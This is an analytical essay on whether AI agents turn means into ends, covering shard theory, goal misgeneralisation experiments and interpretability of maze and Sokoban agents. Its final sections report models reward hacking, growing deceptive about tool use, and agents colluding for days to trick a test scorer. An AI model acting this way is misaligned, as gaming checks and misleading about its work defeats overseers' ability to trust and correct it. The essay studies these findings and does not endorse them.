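Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, attributes something like motives to the parts of a system. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, human values are influences on decisions. Past rewards build these influences, or shards, and particular contexts activate them. For example, a woman tells a joke and her friend smiles. Her brain's reward system responds, and the thoughts that led to the joke become more likely in similar company. Over time she acquires a shard that steers her towards her friends.

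*Shard theory*, a page on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, applies the same idea to artificial networks. It suggests that large shards could be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another, which might explain why people sometimes act against their better judgement.

Shard theory is very close to Woodworth's view. A shard is a learned mechanism that steers other mechanisms once something has aroused it. Pope and Turner also reject the idea that human values are a large set of inherited drives. But a shard needs a reward to form, and in people some of the rewards are inborn. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* repeats Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice and learns to grab the pouch, move around in search of it, and work out where it might be. McDougall could say that hunger supplied all the motivation.

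In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner explained how reward builds such influences. Suppose you eat pizza with friends and enjoy it. The reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the pizza, such as "It'll be fun to hang out with my friends", and also the routine that took your wallet out at the till. It need not create a desire for reward itself. Likewise, if a programmer presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward should strengthen the robot's routines for recognising, seeking and binning rubbish. Turner argued that the robot would be unlikely to seize the button, because its past rewards had not strengthened any computations about it.

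Reward can strengthen a routine without turning it into a motive. In the right circumstances, it makes a person more likely to think of friends or to reach for a wallet. The thought of friends could get someone to go out on a wet evening, but nobody goes to a shop in order to take out a wallet. Reinforcement alone does not explain this difference, just as Woodworth's definition of a drive did not distinguish steering behaviour from wanting something.

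Turner was unsure whether it made sense to describe changes in a network as if they were thoughts in English. He later withdrew one of his arguments, that an agent could not learn to seek reward early in training because it would not yet have a concept of reward. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. In a later post on TurnTrout, he accepts that training could strengthen thoughts of reward that the model already has. He still predicts that ordinary training will not turn a system into one that mainly seeks reward for its own sake.

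### Can an instrumental goal become a final one?

An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it leads to something else, and a final goal for its own sake. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term "intrinsification" for the process by which an instrumental goal becomes a final one. It suggests that this happens in people because getting what they want produces a reward signal in the brain, and that it could feasibly happen in AI systems when certain conditions often accompany success. Mill's account of money is the same, except that it refers to pleasure rather than a reward signal.

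This explanation is incomplete, as the example of the key and the door shows. The key gained value because it regularly came before a reward, and it lost that value once the reward stopped. As long as the association keeps adjusting to the facts, the means still depends on the end. The key would become a final goal only if the agent kept seeking keys even when it could tell that they opened nothing. The saving in effort that Hubinger and colleagues describe is a better reason to expect such behavior.

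Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that confusing means with ends can have very bad results. Their example has three states, which we can picture as waiting for a key, holding it and opening a door. Suppose the agent waits 100 steps on average for a key. Holding the key gives a reward of −1 per step, and opening the door gives a reward of 20 but sends the agent back to wait. The best policy is to open the door each time, which yields a net reward of 19 about every 102 steps.

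Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent holds the key. Opening the door then yields 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.2 per step, while keeping the key yields 1 per step, so the agent keeps the key forever. By the correct measure, it loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result.

The mistake can arise when a system learns its reward function from people's choices. For example, if Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, her AI assistant may conclude that she prefers the taste. Marklund and colleagues show that this mistake can make a common method of learning from such choices go completely wrong. If people judge each step by where it will lead, but the method assumes they judge only its immediate reward, the method will learn to treat the whole value of a situation as its reward.

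This account convincingly explains how a means can become an end, but it does little to support Woodworth's principle. The reward function turns Alice's means into the assistant's end before the assistant has learned any skill, so an agent that holds on to the key is pursuing exactly what its training rewards.

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats instrumental goals as structural features to be managed, and objects to the usual view that they come from badly specified objectives or failures in new situations. This seems right about ordinary planning, since an agent that wants to open a locked door also has to want the key. But the goal of getting the key should disappear when the door is already open.

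### "It runs when called"

A sceptic can answer all this much as McDougall answered Woodworth. A spreadsheet program's sorting routine may run a million times and be improved every year, but it never searches for lists to sort. It runs when another part of the program calls it, returns the sorted list and stops. On this view, a trained network's skill at sweeping or arithmetic is the same kind of machinery, however much training has gone into it.

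*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers some support, noting that standard reinforcement learning has no provision for a system to change its own goals or acquire new values. This is true of what programmers design, but training may still produce new goals within that design. For example, a network might learn to head for red things even if nobody wrote a procedure for acquiring an interest in them.

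Even persistent behaviour may have a simple explanation. *Technical Report* (2025) studied language-model agents that drifted from their assigned goals and found evidence that they were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions.

The sceptic is right that frequent use does not turn a routine into a motive, but a spreadsheet is a less reliable guide to neural networks. A programmer can point to the line of code that calls the spreadsheet's sorting routine. A neural network may have no such line, because many learned computations run side by side and contribute to the same decision. In a sweeping robot, a computation that at first only helps with sweeping may come to influence where the robot goes as well. The sceptic would then have to identify which part of the network is calling the others.

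The sceptic and the shard theorist may also mean different things by a goal. Hubinger and colleagues look for an objective and a search inside the system, because they think behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is an optimiser. Turner counts a system as a reward-seeker if it reliably chooses reward over completing a task, even if it contains no explicit representation of reward. A robot that used a large set of learned rules to scatter dust might therefore have a goal by Turner's standard, but would not be an optimiser in Hubinger's sense.

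### Where the comparison with people fails

Several of these researchers have compared AI systems with people. An AXRP (2023) interview with Pope introduces shard theory as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Hubinger and colleagues compare training with evolution, which selected people for reproduction but left them wanting food and company, and sometimes not wanting children. They call the analogy evocative but say it would not survive intense scrutiny.

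The analogy between living things and AI systems breaks down first over inborn drives. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes living things as having one terminal goal, to survive long enough to reproduce, and regulating their temperature and salt levels as a means to it. McDougall's instincts would fit this scheme well. A network has no body to regulate and no hunger that returns a few hours after it is satisfied. Programmers can reward a network for gathering information and call this curiosity, but the reward comes from the training procedure and can stop when training ends.

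This makes a network a better test of Woodworth's principle in one way. When Allport's musician longed for her instrument, McDougall could say that she now wanted admiration. He could not say this of the robot unless training had also taught it to seek admiration. This is less certain for a language model, because it has learned from text in which people describe their wants. It may have picked up patterns of ambition or pride from that text, even though it inherited neither.

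In another way, the network is a worse test, because its activity cannot show that something is driving it. Unlike Woodworth's kicking baby, a network does nothing until somebody runs the program, and then it produces an output at every step, with or without a motive. The only useful evidence is therefore what it chooses. McDougall would probably have denied that even these choices were strivings, since he thought no machine could foresee a result and desire it.

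The accountant also keeps learning for as long as she works. If she still enjoys finding a missing sum, each success may renew her interest. A network that has stopped learning neither gets nor needs this renewal. Its attraction to keys could last unchanged for years, which we would find very strange in a person.

### How to tell a goal from a routine

A goal lets an agent change its means. If somebody takes away the robot's brush and the robot finds a cloth to use instead, it is doing more than repeating a fixed set of movements. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) emphasise that goals combine with new knowledge. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. Abel and Ho do not offer this as a strict definition of a goal, but it agrees with the outcome devaluation test.

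Goals also combine in a way that routines may not. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that has two routes to a big cheese, one passing a small blue cheese and the other a small pink one. If the rat blends the two routes, it may walk down the middle to the big cheese and miss both small ones. A rat that combines the goals will plan a new route that collects all three.

It would be further evidence if the robot sacrificed its other objectives in order to sweep. It might use up its battery to reach a dusty room, or give up reward for the chance to sweep. A routine that merely ran when triggered would give it no reason to do either. The robot must also be able to detect the loss. An agent that fetches a useless key because its values are out of date is making a mistake, and its behaviour should change once it has the chance to learn.

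The third sign is recruitment, in which the routine influences other routines. If the robot learns to open a cupboard because there is dust inside, sweeping has begun to direct new learning. Researchers could also test a network in a way they can't test a pianist, by weakening the part that controls sweeping and checking whether the robot still plans routes to dusty rooms. If it does, the goal lies in another part of the network, and sweeping is only a means to it. If the robot stops planning those routes but can still plan routes to other places, the part that controls sweeping was also helping to drive it toward dusty rooms.

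Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, proposes detecting mesa-optimisers by measuring how closely a system resembles an ideal agent, defined by a balance of curiosity and control over its surroundings. This method could help find systems with broad ambitions, but it might miss a robot that wanted only to sweep and had no curiosity or desire for control.

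Asking the system is unlikely to settle the matter. Turner points out that if a language model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it may want the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AI systems reason. Allport's advice to take motives at face value is even riskier with a language model than with people, because the model learned to talk about motives from people who had them.

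## What have experiments found in trained AI systems?

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to jump over obstacles and dodge enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it on 100,000 different levels. The agent earned a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still skilfully reached the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin on the way past.

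They call this goal misgeneralisation, where a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that had lost its skills would have run into enemies or got stuck.

The failure rate is hard to interpret, because an agent that cannot see the coin will still bump into it fairly often while moving right. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues' own agent missed the coin somewhat less often than they would expect if the coin were invisible, so it may not have ignored coins completely. But Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked at the internal state of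 a CoinRun agent and found that it did not seem to represent the coin at all.

If the agent never learned to look for coins, then it learned to run right from the start, and running right was not a means that later became an end. Nobody could tell during training, because going right always led to the coin. The remedies fit this explanation. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, repeated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level went for coins wherever they were placed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested a more general method, which trains the agent to limit how far it can fall short of the best possible score. This made agents more robust but did not always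 prevent the failure.

### A goal or a habit of going right?

The CoinRun agent might have a goal of reaching the right-hand end, or just a habit of going right and jumping when something is in the way. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. So the agent's actions and its estimates of reward depended on different features of the level, neither of which was the coin.

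This makes it hard to say what the agent's goal was. McDougall held that striving stops when a creature attains its goal, but this agent ran past the only place where running right had ever earned it a reward, which looks more like a habit. The behavior is also weak evidence that the habit maintains itself, since a network acts at every step anyway. The experiment does show persistence, because the agent kept going to the end of the level after doing so had stopped earning a reward.

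Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way of separating goals from routines. One works out how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. One then does the same for a "device", which follows a fixed rule for responding to what is in front of it. The path counts as goal-directed if

P(path, given an agent) > P(path, given a device).

They tried this on artificial paths through a grid. For paths that went straight to where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. For paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a familiar route, it gave 0.07. However, the devices in this test could respond only to the type of square directly ahead, so a more complicated habit could easily be mistaken for a goal. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

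### Too many keys

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is closer to the idea of a means becoming an end. Their agent explored mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only way to earn a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them and the delay reduced its discounted reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already held.

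Here the agent does give something up, as seeking requires. But it seeks a kind of object, much as the sign-tracking rats sought their lever. It tried to collect a picture of a key, which suggests that the sight of a key was enough to attract it. Nothing shows that it wanted the chance to use a skill.

It is also unclear whether this agent ever collected keys as a means of opening chests. It may have done so at first and later come to want keys regardless, or it may have learned from the beginning to collect keys without connecting them with chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it is a less sparse goal than opening chests. They tracked the agent's rewards during training, but we cannot tell from those rewards which of these happened. Unlike in Marklund and colleagues' example, the reward function was not at fault, because it rewarded only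 opening chests.

Language models can also be drawn to a key they don't need. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B a text map and asked it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through in every run. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. On another map, the researchers put a key on one of two equally short routes. The model picked up this key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same map without a key.

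The model left the useless key alone in 83 per cent of runs, so it does not have much of a drive to collect keys. The prompt had explained what keys and doors were for, so the model may have taken the key as a hint. Its training text may also have included many stories and game guides in which the hero picks up every key. If the model was imitating those characters, we can explain the detours without a goal of its own or a habit formed in these mazes.

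### Where the mouse sees the cheese

Behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a network has a goal or a habit, so some researchers have studied networks' internal workings. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to cheese. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was placed elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right.

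From three measures of distance, the researchers could predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for walking distance, so cheese just behind a wall attracted the mouse more than the length of the walk would suggest. They concluded that the network had several goals and that circumstances determined which one it pursued, as shard theory would predict. But two habits, one triggered by nearby cheese and the other leading to the corner, could produce the same behaviour.

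The researchers found 11 channels in one layer of the network, each a grid of numbers, that tracked where the cheese was. They replaced the numbers in these channels with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at a fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, although moving the real cheese worked better.

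Mini and colleagues then subtracted the network's activity without cheese from its activity with cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the network was running made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. They found that this often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese, and that adding the vector did not make the mouse any keener. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. If either vector measured the strength of a desire, we would expect adding it to strengthen the attraction and subtracting it to weaken the attraction. Subtracting the cheese vector may therefore do more to stop the network from perceiving the cheese than to reduce any desire for it.

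The experiment shows that parts of a trained network can steer it towards particular things, and that the mouse was still drawn to the corner when the cheese was somewhere else. It does not show recruitment, because the network had finished learning and the mouse never did anything new to get the cheese.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

There is much better evidence that a network can plan, which a simple habit of going right does not require. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game without a built-in model of its workings or a built-in planning procedure.

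Researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from an agent's internal activity, which way it would later move or push a box at each square. These classifiers did far better than similar ones given only the board. The predictions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, its plans improved.

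To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues altered them in 200 levels where it could take a short or a long route. They changed its internal activity to represent avoiding the short route and starting along the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which layer of the network they changed, compared with 28 to 34 per cent after random changes of similar size. In 200 other levels, they tried to redirect a box instead and succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent with random changes.

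Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, confirmed the main finding in another network of the same design and found similar mechanisms in four more. They identified 59 channels that stored the planned route. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step cut the proportion of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels erased does not fully explain this difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels still cut the proportion solved by 41.3 per cent.

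This is strong evidence that the agent does more than react to the board in front of it. It also makes the learned optimisers that Hubinger and colleagues described more plausible. However, an agent can plan a route without having an unintended objective. This one plans how to get boxes onto targets, which is what its training rewarded, so it has no apparent goal of its own.

Taufeeque and colleagues had found earlier that such an agent often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster during the pause. The agent is taking extra time to plan, which looks a little like seeking out planning. But extra planning helps it solve hard levels, so the pause is probably just a means to solving them. It would be more surprising if the agent also stopped to plan when only one move was possible.

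### Following a goal through training

Bush and colleagues also examined copies of their agent saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. As the agent's internal plans became clearer, it benefited more from extra time to think. These results show when an ability developed. But to show a means becoming an end, researchers would have to find an agent that at first fetched keys only when a door was locked, and after more training fetched them whether or not a door was locked.

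The closest study so far is Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents learned to find a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 then learned to find a second. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the right object and −0.1 for every other step. Afterwards, the researchers put pairs of objects in a maze and recorded which one each agent reached first, with 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs.

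The agents' preferences were surprisingly orderly. Excluding near-ties, a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in about 90 per cent of the pairs the researchers held back. After training on a second goal, agents still valued the colour or shape of their first goal, even when the second did not share it.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both until the sum reaches a target. The target was about 1.4 in the version that best fitted their agents. Suppose that every colour and shape starts at zero and is equally easy to learn. (In practice, shapes usually mattered more than colours.) The model then gives these values:

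| Training | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

After both stages, red is worth twice as much as black, although only black crosses earned rewards in the second stage. The cross already had some value when that stage began, so black gained less value than it would have by itself. Brown and Young saw both effects in their agents.

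The full model correctly predicted an agent's preference in 87.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 77.3 per cent for a version that left out the first stage. A version given both goals but not their order did almost as well, at 87.1 per cent. So an agent's past affects its preferences, but the order of events explains little of the variation. The study used one kind of network and one learning method, and trained each agent only once.

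This is the persistence of a goal that was an end from the start. The first stage rewarded finding red crosses, and the agent never had to treat finding them as a means to anything else. The second stage gave the agent little opportunity to unlearn this preference, because its mazes contained only the new goal. Brown and Young trained another 190 agents with an unrewarded object in the maze, and some of these may have had the chance to unlearn an old preference, but Brown and Young excluded them from the analysis of persistence.

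### From cheating at tests to other conduct

Language models go through several kinds of training, so what they learn in one might affect how they behave elsewhere. Researchers have studied this with reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward to score well without doing the intended task. For example, a model might learn to make faulty code pass its tests instead of writing code that works.

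*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) followed a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to do this during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a baseline model became less so. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that trained models on low-stakes examples of cheating. The models then found new ways to cheat in new settings, and in some cases misbehaved more broadly. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues on this kind of spread. Brown and Young cite it among several studies that found unexpected and often concerning behaviour in leading models, particularly after further training on new objectives.

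A habit of tricking code tests would not by itself explain why a model becomes deceptive about its tools. The model might have acquired a goal of getting reward by any means. It might also have learned a wrong proxy from the start, such as doing whatever satisfies a grader, which would lead it to cheat in one task and mislead in another. Or it might have taken on a role. Its training text describes many people who cheat at one thing and lie about others, so rewarding it for cheating could make it behave more like them. The title of *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* favours this last explanation. One could test the alternatives by observing the model on tasks that appear to be ungraded. A model playing a dishonest character might go on lying, while one that had only learned to satisfy graders would have less reason to.

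There is no sign that these models deceived anyone to get more chances to cheat at tests, though the spread of misconduct can look like recruitment. The same training may have produced both the cheating and the deception.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research into a security incident in July 2026. It found that AI agents had worked together for days to trick their test's scorer into accepting cheats. Fooling the scorer was a way to get a high score, so this does not show that the agents wanted to cheat for the sake of cheating. To show that, they would have to keep trying to cheat after the score had stopped mattering to them.
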